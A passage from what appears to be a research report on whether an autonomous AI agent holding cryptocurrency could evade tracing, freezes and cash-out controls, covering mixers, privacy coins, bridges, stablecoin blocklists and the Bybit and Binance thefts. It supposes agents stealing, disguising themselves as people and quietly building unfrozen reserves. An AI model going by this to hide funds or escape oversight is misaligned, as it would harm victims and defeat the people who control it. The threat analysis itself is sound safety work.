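Methods for tracing funds work the same way whether the owner is a person or a program. Clustering rules depend on how wallet software behaves, so an agent with a standard wallet should leave familiar patterns. Agents might also cause new errors. Many of the 26 rules that Möser and Narayanan tested rely on technical settings that a transaction shares with later ones. If thousands of agents use the same payment tools with the same settings, those rules may fail to distinguish their transactions.

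An agent also has some advantages over a human criminal. It can create a new address for every payment without getting careless, and it has no use for luxury property. But it has to keep buying computing power. Each payment adds to the blockchain record, and the suppliers may have payment records, login histories and a customer's name.

The ordinary method may fail when investigators try to identify the owner. A trace could lead to a rented server, an exchange account or a person who converts the agent's tokens into cash. The server's customer might be the developer, who never told the agent to steal, or another program. The person converting the tokens might not know that the client was an AI. There may then be nobody to prosecute, as in the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine.

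Lawyers already argue about who moved the funds when the suspect is human. In September 2026, a Maryland security consultant went on trial over the theft of about $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance. His lawyer told the jury that prosecutors couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", as Law360 reports in *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. If a suspect's AI agent had the key, he could also argue that no person made the transfer. Prosecutors would then need evidence of what he told the agent to do, which might be in its instructions and logs but wouldn't be on the ledger.

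The authorities don't always need a suspect to recover money. The FBI recovered most of Colonial Pipeline's ransom payment before any arrests because it had the private key. If an agent stores its key in a file on a rented server, investigators could seize it as they seized the keys in Lichtenstein's cloud account. If the only copy is inside a trusted execution environment, police could seize the machine and stop the spending but might never recover the money.

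Investigators may not realize they are looking for an agent. Marino and Juels want developers to adapt fraud-detection systems to recognize agents' behaviour on blockchains. Attempts to detect agents have so far produced crude results. Hodge's two tests for x402 payments, for example, gave figures that differed more than tenfold.

A machine-learning system might do better with enough examples. Allen and colleagues write that AI tools for analysing blockchains work best in controlled settings with ample training data. But there is no large collection of addresses that agents are known to control. Public registers such as the one proposed in ERC-8004 could supply some, but they would mostly list agents whose owners want others to find them. A system trained on those might learn to recognize shopping agents that operate openly but miss an agent disguised as a person.

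## Whether mixers, privacy coins and bridges defeat tracing

Investigators trace money from one address to the next, so they can lose track of it when they can't link two addresses. Mixers hide which deposit funded which withdrawal, and privacy coins can hide the sender, receiver or amount of a payment. Bridges split the record of a transfer between two blockchains, though most aren't meant to hide anything. Marino and Juels argue that AI agents could use mixers to preserve their pseudonymity. How well that would work depends largely on how many other people's payments look like the agent's.

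### Anonymity sets

An anonymity set is the group of deposits that could have funded a given withdrawal, as far as an observer can tell. Suppose a mixer has received 100 deposits of 1 ETH, and someone withdraws 1 ETH to a new address. If every deposit is equally likely to be the source, each has a 1 in 100 chance.

Other clues usually shrink the set. If 40 of the 100 deposits arrived after the withdrawal, 60 remain. If 20 of those were withdrawn to the addresses they came from, 40 remain. Suppose the new address receives five withdrawals within an hour, and only two people made five or more of the remaining deposits. If one person made all five withdrawals, the observer has two suspects.

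Careless users therefore weaken everyone else's privacy. *Tutela* (2022), which presents a tool for checking privacy on Ethereum, calculates a mixer's true anonymity set by subtracting the deposits that such clues have exposed.

A sum that is large for the pool also stands out. Tornado Cash, the best-known mixer on Ethereum, has a pool that accepts only deposits of 100 ETH. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports that this pool had received 36,274 deposits and paid out 34,865 by August 2024, which left 1,409 in the pool. The thieves who robbed the exchange Bybit in 2025 took about 401,000 ETH, enough for 4,010 deposits. If they had added it all to those 1,409, they would have owned about 74% of the money in the pool, and any long run of withdrawals would probably have been theirs. Someone with only 10 ETH could have made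 a single deposit in the pool for 10 ETH deposits, which had received more than 54,000.

### What mixers hide

Suppose 50 people make a joint Bitcoin transaction, or CoinJoin, in which each puts in 0.1 bitcoin and receives 0.1 bitcoin at a new address. The ledger shows all 50 payers and all 50 new addresses, but not which address belongs to which payer. Anyone who puts in a larger sum gets change, and its unusual amount may be easy to match to that payer. The equal payments also make the transaction easy to recognize as a CoinJoin.

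Tornado Cash, which the US government sanctioned from 2022 to 2025, uses a smart contract and zero-knowledge proofs instead. The user's software creates a secret and sends the contract a fixed sum with a commitment, a digest of the secret that doesn't reveal it. The contract adds the commitment to a public list. Later, the user proves that they know the secret behind one unused commitment on the list, without showing which one, and the contract pays an address of their choice. A third party called a relayer can submit the withdrawal and pay the gas, so the new address doesn't need ether beforehand.

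The ledger still shows the address, time and amount of every deposit and withdrawal. Only the connection between them is hidden.

Cristodaro and colleagues tried to trace about 416,000 withdrawals on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon back to their deposits. They looked for withdrawals to addresses that had also been used for deposits, and for direct transfers between depositors' and withdrawers' addresses. These two rules linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals, depending on the blockchain.

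A third rule matched each remaining deposit with the next withdrawal, which raised the share to 21.1% on BNB Smart Chain and 34.7% on the other two. This rule is much weaker, because in a busy pool somebody will usually withdraw soon after any deposit, whether or not they made it. According to the abstract, these matches have statistical support, but the paper's test concerns direct transfers, and the timing rule is called speculative in the discussion.

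The lower figures are more credible, but they mainly measure how careless users are. A program that never reuses an address would avoid the first rule, so the share of human withdrawals that researchers can link may overstate how often they could link an agent's. But investigators may have exchange records and login data that the researchers lacked.

### Monero and Zcash

Monero hides details of every payment by default. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024) lists its three main techniques. A ring signature mixes the coin being spent with decoys from other people's past payments, and proves that the payer owns one of them without revealing which. Stealth addresses give each payment its own one-time address, so outsiders can't tell that two payments went to the same person. RingCT hides the amounts. The ledger still shows roughly when a payment took place and which coins were in the ring.

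Each ring has 16 members (as of 2023), so a random guess is right 1 time in 16, or about 6%. That is a small anonymity set compared with a busy mixer's, but the number of possible paths can grow with each payment, up to 16³ = 4,096 after three payments in a row. Investigators therefore try to rule out decoys. If they eliminate 12 of the 15 decoys, four candidates remain and a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

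Older versions of Monero were much easier to trace. *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability* (Hinteregger and Haslhofer, 2018) recounts that two 2017 studies found ways to trace most transactions. Some early payments had no decoys, which exposed the coin being spent and ruled it out as the real coin in any other payment that included it. In many other payments, the real coin was newer than all its decoys. Monero has since made decoys mandatory and changed how wallets choose them, so guessing the newest coin no longer works.

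Hinteregger and Haslhofer instead used two offshoots of Monero to trace payments. When a blockchain splits, anyone who already held coins has them on both versions. If they spend the same coin on both, the two rings share that coin but probably few decoys, so comparing the rings can reveal which coin was spent. This method exposed only a small number of payments. When the researchers tested the older rules on those payments, the rules did not do significantly better than random guessing.

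This is good evidence that upgrades made the 2017 results outdated, but it is eight years old and covers only people who watch the ledger passively. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* examines, among other things, bugs in wallet software that can reveal which coins are decoys. An exchange may also know who bought the coins.

Zcash makes privacy optional. Payments between its transparent addresses are as public as Bitcoin's, while payments inside a shielded pool such as Orchard hide the sender, receiver and amount. The money in a shielded payment could have come from any earlier payment in the pool, so there is no short list of decoys to eliminate. However, the amounts that enter and leave the pool are public, so if someone moves 731.26 ZEC in and the same amount comes out an hour later, the two transfers are probably linked. The protection depends on how many people keep money in the pool and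 pay each other there.

Exchanges can make privacy coins less useful to thieves by refusing to trade them. Binance, the largest exchange, dropped Monero in February 2024. Anyone hiding a large sum also has to buy the coins in markets where a large order can move the price.

### What bridges hide

A typical bridge locks or destroys tokens on one blockchain, sends a message to another, and releases or creates tokens there. Swap services such as THORChain also change the currency, for example by accepting ether on Ethereum and paying out bitcoin. Both halves of the transfer are usually public, but an investigator who sees the first half must find the second among all the payments on the other blockchain. According to *ConneX* (2025), this difficulty forces analysts to abandon many trails at the bridge.

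*Bridging the Opacity* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 131 bridges and related services and found that only 22 (16.79%) consistently let the public look up the second half of a transfer. Even these lookup tools can disappear if the service closes, as Multichain's did when that bridge closed in 2023.

The researchers built a system that finds the second half of a transfer without the bridge's help. A language model reads the bridge's public documentation and some example transfers, then works out what information, such as an order number, should appear on both ledgers. Ordinary code then searches for it. They tested the system on 54,578 transfers through seven bridges and report that it correctly matched 92.5%. It also reconstructed more than 1,900 old Multichain transfers, including one that took 144 days to arrive.

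Without shared information, the system has to compare times and amounts, which is much less reliable. Lin and colleagues tested the system by adding fake transfers of the same amount. All matches based on shared information survived, but the survival rate for Ethereum-to-Solana matches based on time and amount fell from 96% to 10% as the number of fakes rose to 16.

Tracing was less accurate in another test. *LOCARD* (2026) describes an AI agent for blockchain forensics. On a small set of transfers from Bitcoin to Ethereum, the agent's first guess was right only 15% of the time, though the right answer was among its top ten guesses 72% of the time. A simple fixed rule scored the same on both measures.

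A bridge often delays tracing but doesn't defeat it. The main exceptions are companies that keep the link between deposit and withdrawal in private records, and services that remove it with zero-knowledge proofs. Lin and colleagues say their system can't match transfers through either.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took ether and related tokens worth about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the tokens in a multisignature wallet, but *RiskTagger* (2025) explains that the thieves had tampered with the web page that the key holders used to approve payments. The key holders thought they were signing a normal transaction, but it gave the thieves control of the wallet. The FBI blamed the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

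The thieves first turned most of the money into bitcoin. By 4 March they had converted 417,348 ETH, or 83% of the total, and spread the proceeds over 6,954 wallets, according to figures from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, that ForkLog reported. THORChain handled 361,255 ETH. CryptoSlate's *Bybit CEO says $1 billion of stolen assets still trackable* reports that 79,655 ETH went through the exchange eXch, which had said in February that it processed only an "insignificant portion" of the money. Another 40,233 ETH passed through a service run by the exchange OKX.

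Zhou's updates, including one reported in Digital Money Box's *Bybit*, divided the stolen money into three parts:

| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | "Gone dark" | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 March | 88.87% | 7.59% | 3.54% |
| 21 April | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |

Two services, rather than advanced cryptography, probably hid the money that investigators could not trace in early March. Zhou said investigators needed OKX's data to follow 23,553 ETH that had passed through its service. That ether and the ether that went through eXch add up to about a fifth of the total, which matches the untraced share. The share then fell, so investigators seem to have recovered some of the trails.

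It rose again as the thieves began mixing their bitcoin. By 21 April they had put 944 bitcoin, worth about $90 million, through Wasabi, a wallet that makes CoinJoins. They also used other mixers, including Tornado Cash. Zhou said most of the untraceable money had gone through mixers and then across bridges to private dealers and to marketplaces where people trade directly with each other.

THORChain carried far more of the stolen money than the mixers did, but its swaps were much easier to trace because users put the instructions for each one, including the destination address, in a public memo. Lin and colleagues matched 754 of the thieves' swaps, worth about $105.6 million, and every match agreed with THORChain's own records.

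The thieves laundered the money even though it could be traced. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic estimated that they laundered more than $1 billion within six months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*. Bybit (2026) reported in August that about $48.4 million had been recovered and a further $30.5 million was frozen at more than 28 exchanges and custodians. Together these are between 5% and 6% of what the thieves took. German authorities had also shut down eXch, and later worked with Swiss authorities to disrupt the mixer Cryptomixer.

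### Seeing, attributing and stopping

Arguments about whether tracing works often confuse three outcomes: finding which addresses hold the funds, identifying who controls those addresses, and freezing or seizing the funds.

In the Bybit case, investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the stolen money after two months, but very little of the total was stopped. They attributed the theft to a North Korean group but couldn't tell from that who later held each part of the money. Bybit's lawsuit of August 2026 lists the people holding or moving the funds as "John Doe" defendants because Bybit doesn't know their names.

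Thieves also linked to North Korea took about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, but stablecoin companies and others froze about $2.85 billion of it, mostly in USDT and USDC, according to CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have Moved $600M Through THORChain*. No company could have frozen the ether in Bybit's wallet that way. The Binance thieves have since moved over $600 million through THORChain, although some of that money may have been counted twice, and $342 million through a CoinJoin service. Researchers could see these sums going in, but the thieves were getting closer to cashing out by late November, as AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026) reports.

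Mixers and privacy coins can therefore defeat tracing, but they work best for sums that are small compared with everyone else's. An AI agent with a few thousand dollars would be much harder to pick out than either group of thieves. The FBI, several analysis firms and a large exchange would also be less likely to look for it.

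## Who can freeze, block or reverse transactions

Tracing stolen money helps little unless someone can stop it from moving. The company that issues a token can usually freeze it. For other assets, whether anyone can intervene depends on the network, because layer-2 operators, bridges, block builders and validators have different powers over the payments they handle.

### How a stablecoin company freezes an address

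Suppose an agent has 5,000 USDT and some ether at the same Ethereum address. Besides its table of balances, the USDT contract keeps a list of blocked addresses. BlockSec, which analysed Tether's freezes in 2025, describes three functions that only the contract's owner can call:

- addBlackList puts an address on the list.
- removeBlackList takes it off.
- destroyBlackFunds erases the USDT held at a blocked address.

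If Tether blocks the agent's address, the agent can't send its USDT, because the contract checks its list of blocked addresses before it moves any tokens. The balance still shows 5,000 USDT, and the agent can still sign a valid payment. A validator may put the failed transfer in a block and collect the gas fee. The agent can still spend its ether, which Tether's contract doesn't control.

If Tether then erases the 5,000 USDT, it can issue 5,000 new ones to the theft victim or the police. This has almost the same effect as reversing the theft, although the original transactions stay on the ledger. Tether says it has returned about 1.2 billion USDT this way, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*.

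Circle's USDC has a similar blocklist. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) records a function for destroying blocked tokens only in USDT. However, Circle could add one to USDC because the contract is upgradeable, meaning that Circle can replace its code while keeping the same address.

### Tether and Circle compared

Wu and colleagues collected every freeze of the two tokens on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. They excluded freezes that the companies later lifted, recoveries of tokens sent by mistake, shared services such as mixers, and addresses that had never held the token.

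| | Tether (USDT) | Circle (USDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses blocked on Ethereum | 1,990 | 123 |
| Amount frozen there | $1.41 billion | $108 million |
| Addresses already empty | 7.3% | 18.7% |
| Steps to freeze an address | Several key holders approve it | One transaction |

Tether froze 13 times as much as Circle, although Ethereum held only about twice as much USDT as USDC in February 2026. Both companies have frozen far more since. Tether put its total at over $2.9 billion in 2025 and claimed more than $7 billion by November 2026. The later figure is plausible, since EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* counts $2.24 billion frozen over the year to about mid-2026, and Tether froze about $1.57 billion more after the Binance theft that October. Circle froze more than $800 million after the same theft, over seven times the amount in Wu and colleagues' data.

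BlockSec reports that Tether will freeze tokens at the verified request of a police agency, without a court order, though it usually requires one to destroy and reissue them. Since December 2023 Tether has also blocked any address on the US Treasury's sanctions list without waiting for a request, and it sometimes acts on its own investigations. In April 2026 it froze $344 million at two addresses based on information from the Treasury and US police. The Treasury publicly linked the addresses to Iran's central bank the next day.

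Circle's terms let it freeze USDC at what it calls "Blocked Addresses" (Elem and Talmon, *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, 2026). Some users think it does so too rarely. After thieves robbed the exchange Drift in 2026, one user urged others to swap USDC for USDT to reward Tether and punish Circle (Fortune, 2026). The supply of the two tokens on the Solana blockchain barely changed over the next day, but Drift said it would use USDT when it reopened.

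The ledger shows every freeze, but usually not the reason for it. Wu and colleagues could match only 41 of the 2,113 addresses in the table to the Treasury's list and another 139 to court records. Tether gives no warning, and BlockSec found that by the end of 2025 Tether had unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it blocked that year. The eventual share may be higher, since addresses blocked in December had little time to be unblocked. A person or company can hire a lawyer to challenge a freeze, but an agent with no lawful owner would have nobody to do this for it.

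### Money that left before the freeze

A freeze is a transaction, so it must be included in a block before the holder moves the money. Wu and colleagues found eight attempts to freeze USDT that failed because Tether hadn't allowed enough gas. In another case, Tether's transaction waited more than three hours because its fee was too low, and the holder moved 100,000 USDT in the meantime. Tether's approval process also causes delays, and holders moved $73.7 million on Ethereum between the first approval and the freeze.

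Estimates of how many addresses were already empty when frozen vary widely. BlockSec puts the share at 33.7% for USDT in 2025, compared with Wu and colleagues' 7.3%. BlockSec includes Tron, the blockchain with the most USDT, and also counts the kinds of address that Wu and colleagues excluded. Neither figure measures how many holders were trying to escape a freeze, because criminals often move money through an address within hours anyway.

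Wu and colleagues found only nine cases in which a holder moved USDT within about four minutes of the freeze, totaling $25.7 million. Addresses that were later frozen sent out far more, about $1.55 billion, between roughly one day and three months before their freezes. Wu and colleagues call this "strategic migration", but they can't tell whether the holders expected a freeze or were making ordinary payments.

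They also model the race as a contest in which each side bids for priority. In its simplest form, the chance that the freeze wins is

P = b₁ / (b₁ + b₂),

where b₁ is the issuer's bid and b₂ is the holder's. The issuer pays its bid either way, while the holder pays only if the money gets out. Suppose $1 million is at stake and the issuer would lose $2 million in penalties if it failed. The two sides would then bid about $490,000 and $364,000, and the freeze would succeed about 57% of the time. Higher penalties would raise both the issuer's chance and its bid.

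Half of the transfers that holders sent privately to block builders paid at most 4% more than the typical gas price in the same block, which is very different from the bidding in the model. The model may describe a future in which both sides are quick and well informed, but so far the bigger problem for issuers has been finding the right address in time.

### Layer-2 networks and bridges

Layer-2 sequencers can delay a payment by not processing it, and some now also reject certain transactions as a safety feature. Elem and Talmon describe a system that Linea added to its sequencer in January 2026, which lets developers list outcomes that should never happen in their contracts. The sequencer simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause a listed outcome. This could prevent thefts, but it also gives the operator another way to block payments.

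Many layer-2 networks also have a security council, a small group whose keys can change the network's contracts in an emergency. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that Arbitrum's council froze 8,426 ETH and 74.6 million ARB, the network's own token, after the Binance theft. People who move ether to Arbitrum give the council power over it, even though no company issues ether.

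Bridge operators have a similar power, because they can stop everyone from getting back the tokens that the bridge has locked. The Balancer theft of November 2025 tested this power and several others. Elem and Talmon recount what happened:

- Balancer's team paused some newer pools, but its power to pause the older ones had expired.
- The board that governs Gnosis Chain's bridge halted withdrawals of several major tokens, including USDC.
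- Sonic, another blockchain, froze the suspected thief's accounts within two hours. The freeze didn't cover every way of authorizing a transfer, and 78.5% of the money there still got away.
- StakeWise, which issues tokens backed by ether, destroyed tokens in the thief's wallet and reissued them to an address its community controlled, recovering $20.7 million. It then held a vote on giving up this power.
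- Gnosis Chain changed its own rules in December to recover another $9.4 million.

StakeWise and Gnosis Chain together recovered at most a quarter of what the thief took. Balancer had let its pause powers expire so that users wouldn't have to trust the team forever. It therefore couldn't pause the older pools when the thief exploited a flaw in them, and their users lost funds.

### Validators that freeze accounts or stop the chain

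On some blockchains, validators can freeze even the native coin. In May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transactions from two of the thief's addresses. Validators and their backers then voted on a software upgrade that would move the money without the thief's signature. Holders of 90.9% of the deposited coins voted in favour, and the Sui Foundation abstained. The upgrade sent the money to a multisignature wallet that needed four of six keys to move funds.

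The thief had a valid private key throughout, but Sui's validators agreed to ignore transactions signed with it. A self-hosted wallet therefore protects its owner only as long as the validators keep applying the usual rules.

Validators can also stop a whole blockchain, which interrupts everyone's payments. BNB Chain's validators did this in October 2022 during a $570 million theft from a bridge. Flow's validators halted their network in December 2025 after someone created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. They later restarted it with restrictions on only 1,060 accounts.

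Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains by the exchange Bybit, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add the ability with minor changes. VeChain objected to being included because its community had voted for the blocklist and no single administrator could use it. That changes how the decision is made, but the owner of a blocked address still can't spend the money.

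How quickly a theft is contained depends largely on how many people must agree. In Elem and Talmon's cases, small groups of key holders typically contained a theft in about 30 minutes, committees in 60 to 90 minutes, and community votes in days. The Sui validators avoided the delay of a vote by freezing first and voting later.

### Censorship on Ethereum and the 2016 reversal

Ethereum's validators have no built-in way to freeze an account. However, after the US Treasury sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in August 2022, some block builders and relays began excluding transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. Others kept including them, so the transactions were usually just delayed.

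The delay depends on the share of blocks that exclude the transaction. If that share is s, and the other blocks include it as soon as they can, the average wait is

12 / (1 − s) seconds.

If half of all blocks exclude a payment, it waits 24 seconds on average instead of 12. The average wait rises to two minutes if 90% of blocks exclude it, and to 20 minutes if 99% do. Such delays could ruin an arbitrage trade but would hardly affect someone paying a monthly server bill. To keep a payment out permanently, validators with most of the deposited ether would have to reject other validators' blocks for including it, which is a much more drastic step than leaving it out of their own.

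Ethereum's community once took back stolen money. In June 2016 an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave the community time to debate what to do. Most adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could claim refunds. A minority refused and kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

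The reversal shows that Ethereum's users can override a private key if enough of them agree. Repeating it would be much harder after an ordinary theft, because the thief can move the ether within seconds and mix it with other people's money long before a vote. Ethereum's users did not reverse even the Bybit theft this way.

### Websites, node companies and cloud hosts

Most people reach a blockchain through a website and a company that runs nodes for them. After the 2022 sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash, its website went offline, and the node companies Infura and Alchemy blocked requests to its contracts. The contracts kept working for anyone who could reach them another way.

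Such blocks work against people who only know how to use the website. An agent that writes its own transactions doesn't need the website, and it can switch to another node company or run its own node. An agent that pays through x402 also depends on a facilitator, which could refuse to submit its payments, but the agent can submit transactions itself if it has ether for gas.

Cloud companies can shut down an agent's server but can't move its money. They are therefore an important control on agents, but almost no help in recovering what agents took.

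### Assets ranked by who can stop them

Going by these powers, an agent's money is easiest to stop at the top of this table and hardest at the bottom:

| Asset | Who can stop it | Who can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge's substitute for USDC on another blockchain | The bridge's operators; Circle, by freezing the USDC behind it; sometimes that blockchain's validators | Individual validators |
| USDC or USDT on a layer-2 network | The issuer; the security council, if there is one | The sequencer's operator |
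| USDC or USDT on Ethereum | The issuer | Block builders, relays and validators |
| Ether on a layer-2 network | The security council, if there is one | The sequencer's operator |
| Sui's own coin | Sui's validators, acting together | Individual validators |
| Ether on Ethereum | Most validators, or most users by adopting new rules | Block builders, relays and validators |
| Bitcoin in a self-hosted wallet | Most of the mining power, or most users by adopting new rules | Individual miners |

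The last two differ mostly in their history. Bitcoin's users have never changed its rules to refund the victims of a theft like the one from The DAO. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while other blockchains have had repeated outages.

The Binance theft of 29 October 2026 is the best test of the ranking because the thieves took many kinds of asset at once. They moved most of the money across ten blockchains within about 20 minutes, according to CNA's *Binance freezes assets after US$6.3 billion heist, crypto industry's biggest*. Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the attack. TRM Labs estimated that four issuers, including Tether and Circle, froze about $2.67 billion in stablecoins altogether.

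The thieves still had more than 420,000 ETH and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. Arbitrum's council had frozen about 2% as much ether, worth some $18 million. Issuers stopped a large amount of money very quickly, but almost all of the ether and bitcoin remained out of reach. The frozen tokens didn't automatically go back to Binance, because a freeze only keeps them where they are.

### Stable dollars and quiet holders

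Agents mostly pay in USDC, often on layer-2 networks, so their money is among the easiest to freeze. Ether and bitcoin are harder to freeze, but their changing prices make it hard to budget for a server bill in dollars.

An issuer can freeze only the addresses it knows about, so a holder who attracts no attention may never have funds frozen. Tether froze $1.26 billion on Ethereum and Tron in 2025, less than 1% of the $185 billion of USDT that existed in April 2026.

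A small balance does not always keep an address from being blocked. Of the 4,163 addresses that Tether blocked in 2025, 767 held some USDT but less than $10,000. Tether seems to have blocked many of them because they were linked to a larger case. An agent that accepts payments from strangers could likewise be blocked for receiving stolen tokens. BlockSec has a reason to stress this danger because it sells software that screens for such tokens, but the risk follows from how blocklists work.

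How an agent gets its money probably matters more to whether it can be frozen than how much it has. A theft gives investigators a victim, a time and an address to start from, as it did at Binance. They have no such starting point when an agent slowly saves its earnings or diverts small sums that nobody misses. Issuer freezes are therefore a much better defence against large thefts than against an agent that builds up a modest reserve unnoticed.

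## Spending and selling large holdings

Even if nobody has frozen an agent's cryptocurrency, the agent still has to find someone who will accept it. After the Binance theft, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told CNA that the thieves would have to move the funds "off the blockchain" before they could use them. That is probably true for a government buying weapons parts, but an AI agent mainly needs computing power and online services. Some sellers of those accept cryptocurrency directly, so an agent with modest needs might never have to cash out.

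### Routes from coins to goods and cash

There are five main routes. Terms differ between companies and countries, so this table gives only the general pattern.

| Route | Who checks identity | Usual limits | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The exchange, and the bank that receives the money | Withdrawal caps, which rise as the customer supplies more documents | A trading fee, commonly 0.1% to 1%, and a withdrawal charge |
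| Over-the-counter broker | The broker, if it follows the law | A minimum trade, often $100,000 or more | A margin within the quoted price |
| Peer-to-peer trade | The platform, if there is one; the bank, if the buyer pays by transfer | What the other person can pay | A worse price, often by a few percent |
| Card or voucher bought with coins | The card's issuer; for small vouchers, sometimes nobody | Spending caps on cards; face value and choice of shop on vouchers | A conversion charge or the reseller's margin |
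| Merchant that takes coins | Often nobody for digital goods; a delivery needs an address | What the merchant sells | The network fee, and sometimes a processor's charge |

An exchange is the most common off-ramp. The customer sends it coins, sells them for dollars or euros, and withdraws the money to a bank account, usually one in the same name. A company can also open an account and let its software trade, so an agent with a willing owner can use an exchange at any hour, but an agent with no owner can't complete the application. The exchange also records the account holder's name, which the travel rule may require it to send with a transfer.

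An over-the-counter broker buys a large holding at one agreed price and resells it gradually. This keeps the seller from pushing down the public price, and the broker charges for taking the risk. Private dealers took some of the money stolen from Bybit, so not every dealer turns away suspicious customers. A dealer who knows the seller has few alternatives can demand a much lower price.

In a peer-to-peer trade, the holder sells coins directly to a buyer, often through a platform that keeps the coins in escrow until the buyer pays. This suits sellers who can receive a bank transfer or meet the buyer in person. An agent can do neither, so it would have to trust somebody to collect the money for it.

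Cards and vouchers let the holder buy from shops that have never dealt with cryptocurrency. The card's issuer converts the coins, and the shop receives an ordinary card payment. An agent could use a card only if a person or company had applied for it. A voucher is easier to get, but it works only at one shop or chain, and the shop can still refuse the order.

### What an agent can buy without a bank

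Paying directly in cryptocurrency suits an agent better than a person, because few landlords or grocers accept it and an agent needs neither. Sellers on x402 already offer data, code checks and answers from AI models for a few cents each, and some hosting companies, domain sellers and freelancers also take cryptocurrency. Spore.fun's surviving agent had enough in its wallet to pay for years of hosting. In late 2026, an agent could probably buy everything it needs to keep running at a small scale without using a bank, although it would have fewer suppliers to choose from and some would still ask it to identify itself.

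Lists of merchants that "accept crypto" are a poor guide to what crypto can buy. A shop may take coins through a payment company that runs its own checks, or advertise the option but rarely use it. Sales are a better measure, and Bitquery's figures for x402 suggest that few sellers make regular sales.

Sellers also prefer particular coins. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Ripple's 13 million AI agent payments on the XRP Ledger settled in stablecoins, not XRP, the ledger's own coin. An agent that holds another coin will often have to convert it before paying, at whatever price the market offers.

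Some of the largest companies refuse AI agents no matter how they pay. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon blocked it about two weeks later. Users now see a warning that access by an unauthorized AI agent breaks Amazon's terms. Amazon complains that Meta didn't tell it about the service and that Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent. Meta replies that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and that users approve every purchase. Daodu points out that Amazon can't check these safeguards because they operate inside Muse. JPMorgan Chase has also barred outside agents from its customers' accounts.

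Cryptocurrency wouldn't have helped Muse, because Amazon objected to who was shopping and on whose authority. A private key proves that the payer controls the money, but not who is shopping or who authorized the purchase. The Boston company Proof is trying to solve this with a protocol called x401, which lets a website demand evidence that an agent represents a particular person. Proof verifies that person's identity with a government ID and a biometric signature.

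If many sites adopt x401, an agent might pay through x402 without an account and still have to name its owner before the sale. That would be a nuisance for a shopping agent and a serious obstacle for an agent with no owner. Proof sells identity checks, so its support for them is not evidence that merchants will want them. A seller of two-cent weather reports has little reason to turn customers away, but a company that rents out thousands of processors has much more to lose from an unknown customer.

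### What a pool will pay

An agent that holds an unpopular token has to sell it before it can buy much. The price on a website is usually the price of the last small trade, and multiplying it by the number of tokens gives a value that the holder may be unable to collect. For a pool that follows the x · y = k rule, the share of the quoted value that a seller receives is

1 / (1 + Δx / x),

where Δx is the amount sold and x is the amount of that token already in the pool.

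Suppose an agent has 500 million tokens quoted at $0.02, or $10 million on paper. The only pool holds 10 million tokens and $200,000 in USDC. The agent is selling 50 times the pool's reserve, so it receives 1/51 of the quoted value, or about $196,000. Smaller sales from the same holding would go as follows, if the pool charges no fee:

| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Received | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
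| 100,000 | $2,000 | $1,980 | 99% |
| 1 million | $20,000 | $18,182 | 91% |
| 10 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| 100 million | $2 million | $181,818 | 9% |
| 500 million | $10 million | $196,078 | 2% |

The sale can never bring in more than the $200,000 in the pool. Once the agent has sold 100 million tokens, another 400 million add only about $14,000. Splitting the sale into smaller trades helps only if other people buy between them, because otherwise the pool pays the same total for 500 million tokens whether the agent sells them in one trade or a thousand. A creator who launches a token and keeps most of the supply therefore depends on a continuing stream of buyers.

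Sellers of valuable assets can make the same mistake by choosing a pool that is too small. Protos' *Inside DeFi 008* describes a swap that lost 99.93% of its value. In a single pool that followed the formula, a seller would have to sell more than 1,400 times the pool's reserve to lose that much. The user had accepted warnings about the price, apparently on a phone. The trading service CoW Swap defended not blocking such trades by saying that stopping people from trading can also lead to terrible outcomes, for instance in a crash.

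An agent can calculate the loss before it signs, so it should be less likely than a hurried person to accept such a price, provided it makes the calculation and acts on the result. The exchange's contract can also enforce a minimum amount to receive, which protects the agent even if it skips the calculation or ignores the result.

### Lobstar Wilde

The agent Lobstar Wilde, which gave away its tokens by mistake, is a real example of the difference between quoted and collected value. Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, built it to manage and give away its own memecoin. On 22 February 2026, a user on X asked it for 4 SOL. According to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, the agent sent about 52.4 million tokens, or 5% of the supply, instead of the intended 52,439. Pash later published a technical account of the error, which involved a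 crash in an earlier session.

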